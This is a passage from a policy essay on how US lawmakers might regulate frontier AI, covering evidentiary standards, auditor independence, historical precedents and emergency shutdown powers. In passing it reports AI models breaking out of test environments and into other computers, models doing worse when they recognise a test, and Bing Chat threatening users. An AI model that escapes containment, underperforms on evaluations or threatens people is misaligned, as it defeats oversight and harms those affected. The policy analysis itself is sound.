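The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum that states could exceed. So far it is only an outline, which two Democrats and a Republican published on November 19. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, allow civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Rep. Sara Jacobs's main reason for proposing it is that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,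 2026). As in California, near-misses accompany a proposal for emergency powers, which the state laws passed before those incidents lack.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), their September 2026 bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Congress could probably pass such a ban without proving the danger, because courts let it act on rational speculation in most economic matters. Persuading legislators is harder. The losses from a ban would be large and certain, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely or expects the first clear evidence to come too late to use. The break-ins support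 a duty to report and contain such events much more directly than they support a ban.

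## Who has the authority to decide that the evidence is enough?

When the Exxon Valdez ran aground, nobody had to take Exxon's word that there was oil on the beaches, though people argued about the remedy. AI test results, however, come from specialists, often inside the company that a rule would bind, and almost everyone else has to trust them.

A disagreement from November 2026 shows how awkward this can be. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI. The company reaches it when its models' abilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR investigated for months with deep access to the company. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its estimate as roughly a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3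 times, and notes that Anthropic redacted part of the findings. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published report that the company had already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted passages.)

The estimate is so close to the threshold that honest readers can disagree about whether it has been crossed. The company that must act on the answer also wrote the threshold and decided what to redact, and a legislator cannot check either reading.

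Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar problem of legitimacy in forecasts of extinction, and better tests would solve only part of it. In the earlier worked example, the rule was justified once a legislator's estimate of danger reached 40 per cent. Test results can move the estimate above or below that threshold, but the threshold came from the cost of the rule and the size of the catastrophe. Researchers know more than other people about what a model did in a test, but they have no special authority over how much a society should give up to be safer.

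### The argument over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and Arora, published a short statement titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal policy" needs to meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law could do more harm than good if legislators don't understand the risks. They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

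They also proposed a blueprint of policy responses to possible discoveries, much like the tripwires described earlier. This seems the strongest part of their case, because legislators could decide how much risk to accept before anyone knows which company will lose from the decision.

*Rules for Robots*, from the free-market think tank CEI, calls for an even higher standard. It holds that a few isolated examples can't justify regulation, and that someone must first prove the problem is substantial and typically systemic. No early rule against a new kind of catastrophe could easily pass that test, since even the first accident would be an isolated example.

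Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get. Researchers mostly study what they can measure easily and what has happened before, and companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Fear of lawsuits discourages candid incident reports and also affects what companies write down internally. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who warn about engineers' emails describing possible flaws.

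Their main historical warning comes from tobacco regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with the tobacco industry is fair about the tactic of demanding more proof, but less fair about the evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and the harm showed up in death records. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and a person who asks for more evidence may simply want to know whether the danger is real.

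Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen researchers had commercial ties that the statement did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had founded AI or data companies. After publication, the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say which. This poor disclosure is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it. The statement also supported transparency requirements that could burden those companies.

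In July 2025 the seventeen and three others set out their position in more detail and listed several of their industry ties. They acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also observed that fields differ in what they count as evidence. Health officials mostly rely on trials and observed outcomes, while economic policymakers also accept forecasts.

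By then the two groups agreed on a good deal. Casper and colleagues had conceded that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. Most of their fifteen proposals would require companies to produce documents, such as risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully put in place only one of the fifteen, a government institute for AI safety.

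Neither group said how to tell when the evidence is good enough for a costly rule. Bommasani and colleagues did not define "highly committal" or "high". Casper and colleagues complained that some of the proposed milestones were so vague that existing research might already meet them, but they gave no figure either. A standard that doesn't specify how much evidence is enough favours whoever benefits from waiting, even if the people who proposed it did not intend this.

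### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Some critics have accused Anthropic of it because they consider its proposals too strict, and others because they consider them too weak.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, long supported only disclosure rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explained that a stricter law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the most important risks. He thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had changed this. He now wanted something like aircraft certification, in which outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers and the government could block a model that failed.

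On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, naming five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of progress overall. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

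David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". His argument is about fixed costs. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That is 0.025 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10 per cent for a start-up that takes in $50 million. A rule that applied to both could protect the large company from competition by the start-up.

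The force of this objection depends on who has to comply. According to Quartz (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The invented start-up would be exempt. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a later Anthropic draft in October, warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about any threshold based on computing power alone, because computing gets cheaper and more companies cross the line each year. A revenue condition would solve most of that problem, but it would also exempt small developers whose downloadable models might be dangerous.

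A slowdown can also benefit the leading company in a subtler way, because if every company must wait equally long, the leader stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

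Under Anthropic's much shorter voluntary version of the speed limit, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Amodei could answer that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. That is a good argument for a law, and it also means a company's voluntary measures are a poor guide to what it would consider safe without rivals.

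### The complaint that company-backed rules are too weak

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill's main mechanism, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), starts with independent evaluators, who would assess the developers and their models and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. It would have to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

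Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists several objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.
- The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.
- The judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but the draft did not mention the harm from failing to block it.
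- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, while the bill would override state laws on frontier AI.

The word "imminent" may matter more than any of these. Doubt was enough for Anthropic to add protections to Claude Opus 4, but a government lawyer with nothing more would almost certainly lose under the draft. The bill would have put a heavy burden of proof on the state, the reverse of the company's own policy. (The two measures are different, since adding filters costs much less than suspending a model. Even so, the draft has nothing between a report and a court order for evidence of that kind.)

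TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the language on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. By November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

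Self-interest is one explanation for the draft, and fear of the government is another. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and a company in that position has reason to want a judge between itself and the White House. Hashim accepts this motive but thinks it produced a bad bill.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and nineteen other campaign groups urged the Senate to give the government, "not AI companies", the power to set binding safety standards. They also asked it to require independent audits and leave states free to set stricter rules.

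The record so far gives some reason to worry that industry has captured legislators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that modest bills that mirror industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Captured legislators would produce this pattern, but so would cautious ones who thought the evidence supported only modest rules.

### When should people believe a company's evidence?

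Evidence from a company with an interest in the result still has value, but that interest changes how much the evidence should count. In the earlier worked example, a red-team finding raised a sceptical legislator's estimate of danger from 10 to 50 per cent, because testers get that finding with 90 per cent of dangerous technologies and 10 per cent of harmless ones.

Suppose the company would gain from a strict rule, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it would announce an alarming result whatever its test showed. The announcement is then only about 2.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so the legislator should raise the estimate to 22 per cent and still vote against the rule. If a laboratory with no stake in the outcome does its own test and also finds the danger, the estimate rises to about 72 per cent.

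Now suppose that the company would lose from the rule and hides 30 per cent of its alarming results. The alarming results it does publish are still nine times as likely if the danger is real, so they should count in full. Its clean results should count for less. If a legislator starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real, a clean result from an honest company should lower that estimate to 10 per cent, but one from this company should lower it only to 28 per cent.

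Tobacco companies were in the second position, since admitting the danger would have cost them sales. AI companies can be in either. A developer that warns about downloadable models may be trying to restrict its rivals, and one that reports a clean test of its own model may have left something out. Anthropic's account of its own break-ins deserves more trust than either of those claims because the disclosures embarrassed the company. Self-interest is harder to judge when a company announces that its model is frighteningly good at hacking, because the warning also advertises the model's capabilities to customers and investors.

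Other signs of sound evidence can be checked without guessing at motives. The company should choose the test and the threshold before it sees the results, and publish the total number of tests it ran along with those that found something. It should also let outsiders run tests, including some they design themselves, because rerunning the company's tests would mostly reproduce any flaws in them.

### Who could make the decision?

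Several institutions could decide that the evidence justifies a rule, and each has a different claim to authority.

| Who decides | Why people might accept the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters can remove its members | Slow, with little technical knowledge |
| Agency | Experts must give reasons that courts can review | Needs a law first, and may grow close to the industry |
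| President, through informal agreements | Voters elected the president, who can act in days | No published standard, and favouritism is hard to detect |
| Private auditors | They may have the best technical access | Nobody elected them, and companies often pay them |

If none of them acts, the companies decide by default, which some politicians prefer. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that tech companies, not Congress, must be responsible for AI safety (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

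The president can respond fastest. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily in June, the same month it restricted Anthropic, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The administration may have had good evidence, but without a published standard, nobody outside it can tell whether it would have treated a company it liked better the same way. Amodei's June proposal included safeguards against political favouritism, which any power to block a model would need.

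Auditors depend on AI companies for work. Anthropic's draft would have let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluator would still hope to be hired again, so that rule would leave in place the soft pressure that METR's employee described to California's senators.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, which the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013, auditors were instead assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would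 achieve alone. Spot checks would also be harder for AI, because people still disagree about what to measure, whereas an inspector can simply measure a factory's pollution again.

The most defensible arrangement would probably divide the decision. A legislature would set the acceptable level of risk, auditors the companies did not choose would take the measurements, and an agency would decide in public whether the measurements show that a model exceeds it. This would take longer than direct intervention by the White House, so the agency might also need the power to suspend a model for a few weeks while it decides.

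### What can opinion polls legitimise?

Politicians on every side cite public opinion. AP-NORC, a polling centre, reported in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. But this view of the general pace is weak evidence that they would accept a particular rule, which depends on what they expect to lose by it.

In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. This is decent evidence that most people would accept some delay, though the question did not specify how much. It also combined AI safety with data security, so people who care mainly about their personal data would have given the same answer as people who fear a pandemic.

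The wording of a poll can reverse its result. In the summer of 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls of Californians that described SB 1047 as a bill to require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm. Between 59 and 70 per cent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents in its own polling that it would create a new state agency and could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines. Only 28 per cent supported it and 46 per cent opposed it. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so each poll largely measured how people reacted to its description of the bill.

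Polls can still help with the public's part of the decision, which is how much people will give up for how much safety. But majority support doesn't make a weak test result stronger, and few voters have a view on whether the threshold should be 50 casualties or 100. Elections confer more authority than polls because the winners have to answer for what they do. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they may push for AI legislation. But people voted on many issues in November, so the result is hardly a mandate for any particular bill.

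### Should rules rest only on evidence that outsiders can reproduce?

One remedy for this distrust would be to base binding rules only on findings that outsiders can reproduce. Companies could no longer shape the law with tests that nobody else can run, and a company that disputed a finding could point to the step that failed.

However, some findings are dangerous to publish. VandeHei and Allen report that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so describing it does limited harm. Cryptographers formed an emergency group to review such discoveries. If the attack had been practical, the details that let honest experts check it would also have let criminals use it. Publishing a working method for making a pathogen would be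 worse, because people can't replace their immune systems the way they can replace encryption software.

Strictly requiring outsiders to repeat a test before it can justify a rule would also reward secrecy. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, so a company could prevent a rule by refusing. Rules would be hardest to write for the models that the company considered too dangerous to release. Near-misses often wouldn't count as evidence either, since nobody can repeat a real incident, such as a model breaking into a company.

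A better requirement would adapt the confidential review that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for research papers. Cleared reviewers at a government institute could repeat the dangerous tests, and companies that a rule would bind could send their own cleared experts to challenge the results. People would still have to trust the reviewers, but they could choose an institution that has no product to sell, and several institutes in different countries could check one another.

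Legislators would also need to decide what happens when a company denies access. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem. If one side in a lawsuit deliberately destroys a document, an American judge may let the jury assume that it would have hurt that side's case. An AI law could likewise let the regulator treat a model as dangerous until its developer allows an independent test, so that secrecy would put the company at a disadvantage.

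## How can an early rule be kept open to correction?

Whoever decides that the evidence is good enough will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier worked example, an early rule was better than waiting only if the government would reliably repeal it once it proved unnecessary. Governments don't have a good record of this, but biologists in the 1970s came close. They restricted a new kind of experiment before it had hurt anybody, and the restrictions began to loosen within three years.

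### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and to copy the result, called *recombinant DNA*, inside bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the suspected danger.

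The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and showers. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. NIH's advisers ranked the experiments largely by guesswork. They assumed that DNA from our closer relatives was more likely to carry something harmful to us, so primate DNA needed stricter containment than bird DNA. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment outright.

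The guesses soon looked too cautious. Researchers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* and found that it died out in the gut within days. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that added DNA was very unlikely to turn this strain into an epidemic germ. In a P4 laboratory, NIH scientists also tested something close to the feared event by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

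The guidelines were easier to correct because they were not set by statute. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and passed none, so NIH's director could change them after taking advice and publishing a proposal. The director could also lower the containment level for one kind of experiment without declaring the whole technology safe. And because most of the work had continued, each year added evidence about its safety, which a total ban would have prevented.

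In the historian Susan Wright's less flattering account, scientists wanted to be rid of the rules, a new industry was forming, and the Falmouth conclusion about epidemics barely addressed other dangers, such as harm to laboratory workers. Nothing terrible has happened since, so the decision looks right, but the people who judged the evidence had a strong interest in finding the rules unnecessary.

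The rules hindered some research while they were in force. In 1978 a Harvard group wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required a P4 laboratory. The group flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, worked there for weeks, and found that contamination had led it to clone the rat gene instead. The start-up Genentech had already made human insulin using DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which was not subject to the strictest requirements. The guidelines therefore strongly influenced who made human insulin first, but they didn't keep insulin from patients.

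### Does the case carry over to AI?

Critics of the comparison point out that only a few laboratories could do this work in 1974. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so AI looks easier in this respect, at least until a developer publishes a model's weights and thousands of people can alter it.

Funding is a bigger difference. Berg wrote in 2008 that most of the scientists at Asilomar worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, but it had no power over a company that took none. AI guidelines enforced through grants would bind university departments but no frontier developers.

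In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of ordinary residents to study them. The board recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the city made the federal guidelines, with those additions, binding on everyone, including companies. Biotechnology companies later clustered there, so the rule can't have deterred them much.

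The mouse experiment is probably the hardest part to copy for AI. Unlike bacteria, AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. Users can also give a model new tools after testing, whereas a weakened strain of bacteria stays fairly weak. It may therefore take much longer to get evidence good enough to relax an AI rule.

### Why ignorance can favour a rule

The 1976 guidelines combined substantive rules, such as the six bans, with process rules, such as the requirement that universities set up committees to review each project. Most of the bans are gone, but the committees still exist.

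Casper and colleagues think process rules should come before substantive ones. They compare a ban on a food ingredient, which is a substantive rule, with a duty to print nutrition facts, which is a process rule. If nobody knows whether the ingredient is harmful, the ban may deprive people of it for nothing. The label is especially useful in that case, because information helps most when people have the least of it. Uncertainty about harm can therefore be a reason to delay the ban but require the label sooner.

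How precise a rule must be depends on how much harm its errors could do. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, so a ban based on it could block harmless models. A duty to register models above the same crude threshold would, at worst, make a few companies fill in unnecessary forms, a burden Casper and colleagues call practically negligible.

Food labels also show how a disclosure rule can lead to a restriction. American manufacturers had to list trans fat on labels from 2006, and many removed it from their products. In 2015 the FDA decided that its main source was no longer generally recognised as safe, and then phased that ingredient out.

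The first objection is that the rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to meet the most demanding items on their list, such as risk assessments. That is true of those developers, though a promise burdens them less than a legal duty would. Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This seems mostly right, though a company could still worry, with some reason, that officials will read an ambiguous result in the worst way.

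Methodologists worry more about false assurance than about paperwork. In comments on a proposal from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the most important requirements depend on things that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. An audit done without them can still produce a clean report, which may falsely reassure legislators. Boeing's nail test gave similar false assurance about the 787 battery. A reporting rule should at least make companies state which dangers their tests could not have detected.

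Some process rules also never lead to protection. In 1996 Congress told the EPA to screen pesticides for effects on human hormones. The agency sent out its first test orders in 2009, and by 2015 the results showed that more than a dozen chemicals needed further tests. In 2021 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency had not ordered those tests. ARI (2026) and its allies made a similar complaint about AI in a September 2026 letter to the Senate, arguing that voluntary transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. The obvious remedy is for the law to state what must happen after a bad result.

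### Duties that tighten as models improve

A law can do this with a series of tripwires like those described earlier, which impose stricter duties as a model reaches each stated level of ability. A developer might have to report at the first level, add filters at the second and get permission to release at the third. A company whose models stay below the first level would have few duties.

A law could require stronger security against theft for riskier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. When the paper appeared in September 2024, no AI company met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The law could demand that level for a model that helps with serious cyberattacks, and the fourth or fifth for one that a hostile state would want to steal.

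The weakness is that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after release, when a thief may already have a copy. The same paper therefore defends computing power as a substitute, because a company knows how much it will use before training starts. The paper expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few models. This would keep the burden small, but if developers learn to train with less computing power, next year's model could be as dangerous as this year's and still fall below the threshold.

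A sensible law would use computing power to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide what else they must do. Test awareness makes the second part harder, because a model that recognizes a test and does worse on it could score below a level its abilities have reached.

Most proposals describe only how rules would tighten. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments agree on safeguards now, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve. A blueprint from ARI (August 2026) comes closer to allowing rules to loosen. The federal government would set binding standards in repeated cycles, drawing on industry practice and its own technical analysis, and its examiners would check that developers follow them. Either proposal would be easier to correct if it also specified what evidence would remove a duty. For example,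 a duty to filter biology questions could end if two large trials found that unfiltered models gave novices no material help.

### Do expiry dates and reviews work?

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A *review clause* requires somebody to study the law by a certain date but leaves it in force. Both are meant to overcome inertia, and their record is mixed.

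Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states copied it within a few years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. Texas kept its system, which has a permanent staff, and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies.

Legislators can also renew expiring rules out of habit. After September 11, Congress gave sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and extended the deadline for the other two. In 2013 the public learned that the government was using one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the practice when the power came up for renewal in 2015. Ending it probably took both the disclosure and the deadline.

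A sunset clause can also end a rule that people still want. In 2007 the United States began requiring high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. This was an early rule, because no terrorist had caused a mass-casualty release from an American plant. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. One senator objected to a quick vote, the Senate left for its summer break, and the programme lapsed even though nobody had found that the danger was gone.

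A rule can include a clause that requires the agency to review it later, but the agency can satisfy that clause by writing a report that changes nothing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied reviews that nine agencies conducted between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do led to action more often, presumably because somebody already suspected a problem.

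California's SB 53 has a weak review clause. From 2027, a state department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the legislature can ignore the advice.

Rules without a deadline can outlast their reasons by decades. In 1985, when HIV tests were new and unreliable, the FDA told American blood banks to turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, even once. By the early 2000s, laboratories could detect an infection within about two weeks. The FDA kept the lifetime ban until December 2015, then replaced it with a one-year wait. It cut the wait to three months in April 2020, after the pandemic caused a blood shortage, and switched to asking all donors the same risk questions in 2023. As with drug approval, hardly anyone could see the harm from being too cautious.

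A better clause for AI might combine the two tools. An independent body would have to publish its findings six months before the expiry date, and the rule would continue for one more year if the legislature failed to vote. That would prevent the rule from lapsing by accident, though the legislature could still postpone the vote a year at a time.

### Provisional rules with a duty to find out

International trade law has a tool designed for weak evidence. Members of the World Trade Organization must normally base food safety and quarantine rules on a scientific assessment of the risk. Article 5.7 of the agreement on these rules, known as the SPS Agreement, makes an exception. A government may act provisionally if:

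- the scientific evidence is insufficient to assess the risk
- it bases the measure on the pertinent information available
- it seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A rule must meet all four conditions, and Japan lost a case over the last two. To keep out the codling moth, whose larvae eat fruit, Japan made exporters prove that their pest treatment worked on each variety of apple, cherry and other fruit separately. The United States argued that a treatment proven on one variety would work on the others. In 1999 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, because it had neither looked for the evidence needed to settle the question nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time.

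This suits AI rather well, because it makes the state responsible for resolving its uncertainty. A regulator that required filters because nobody could rule out a danger would have to start a trial to find out whether the danger was real. The mid-2025 laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, a small sum compared with the cost of restricting a frontier model for years.

Article 5.7 doesn't say how long a reasonable period is, so a government can keep its rule for as long as the evidence stays unclear, provided it keeps looking for more. Japan had to defend its delay only because another country was losing sales. An AI law would need a fixed date for review, and would have to let the regulated companies go to court if the regulator had not begun its research.

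### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear and biological safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a congressional proposal from November that names no sponsor, would sort models into hazard levels. The government would set the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, attach safeguards to each level, and test the scheme against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check the safeguards during development.

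The proposal is based on two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far significant harm from an accident could reach: beyond the site, across it, or only close by. The Centers for Disease Control sets four biosafety levels, which closely resemble NIH's P1 to P4. Levels like these make a rule easier to correct because officials can move a single AI model or germ up or down without rewriting the law.

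Hazard categories work best where somebody can measure the hazard. The nuclear categories depend largely on how many grams of each radioactive material a building holds, and nobody can measure a model's danger that way. Gibbons (2026) argues more broadly in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The biological comparison seems closer, since biosafety levels began as expert guesses and improved with experience. But the framework calls for its levels to be published within six months, while the Institute for Security and Technology expects the necessary methods to take years. The first version would be mostly guesswork, as in 1976, and whoever writes it should plan to revise it.

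The examiners might help with that, because they would see evidence that companies don't publish. But they could also grow too friendly with the companies they examine. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant, generally moves them within seven years.

### When should a government be able to shut a model down?

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, with a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. California's recommended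 shutdown power would be narrower and apply in emergencies.

An emergency power needs a trigger that people can observe. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm. This appears to be the bill that The Framework Podcast (2026) calls the Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act. Capability is a poor trigger for an emergency power. OpenAI already places GPT-6 Astra at its own "Critical" level for hacking, so an official might claim the power to shut it down at any time.

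A purely automatic trigger can go wrong too. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if a main index fell by 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the rule closed the markets twice in its first four days. To their credit, regulators quickly suspended it.

Consider this draft for AI:

*The regulator may suspend a model for up to 14 days if logs or two independent sources show that it is operating other people's computers without permission, and its developer has not shown within 12 hours of being told that it can stop it.*

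The 2026 break-ins are a useful test of the trigger. OpenAI's models were loose for five days, so the trigger could have caught them if somebody had traced the intrusion to OpenAI in time. It would not have helped with Anthropic's four cases, which the company found weeks or months after they ended. The visa applications would not have set it off either, which seems right because the forms were open to the public. The trigger would also miss a person who used a model to make a pathogen. People would be ill by the time anyone noticed, so the law has to deal with that risk before the model is released.

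False alarms would come from hired security testers who strayed beyond their contract, or from criminals using a stolen account. Suppose the regulator receives 1,000 plausible reports a year and five are real emergencies. With invented but not absurd error rates, the draft might perform as follows, compared with a stricter version that waits for a government laboratory to confirm each report:

| | Draft trigger | Stricter trigger |
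|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 4 | 3 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 20 | 2 |

Five out of six suspensions under the draft would be mistakes, but the draft would still be the better rule if the benefit of catching one more emergency outweighed the harm of 18 false alarms. If each false alarm cost $100 million, the emergency would have to cost at least $1.8 billion. If the regulator could suspend only the model's ability to act on other computers and still let people ask it questions, a false alarm might cost $10 million, and the emergency would have to cost at least $180 million.

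A rule could also require the regulator to ask a developer for proof of its precautions before any suspension. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that their draft would have overridden state AI laws. A good answer to such a request could spare the developer a shutdown, and the regulator would have better evidence for a suspension if the developer could not answer.

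Someone must be able to act within hours, which rules out a legislature and probably a full trial. Aviation has a workable answer. In an emergency, the FAA can immediately suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there really is an emergency. The board must answer within five days, and it decides the whole case within 60 days. An AI regulator could also act first and then face a similarly quick review, and the suspension would end automatically if the reviewer missed the deadline.

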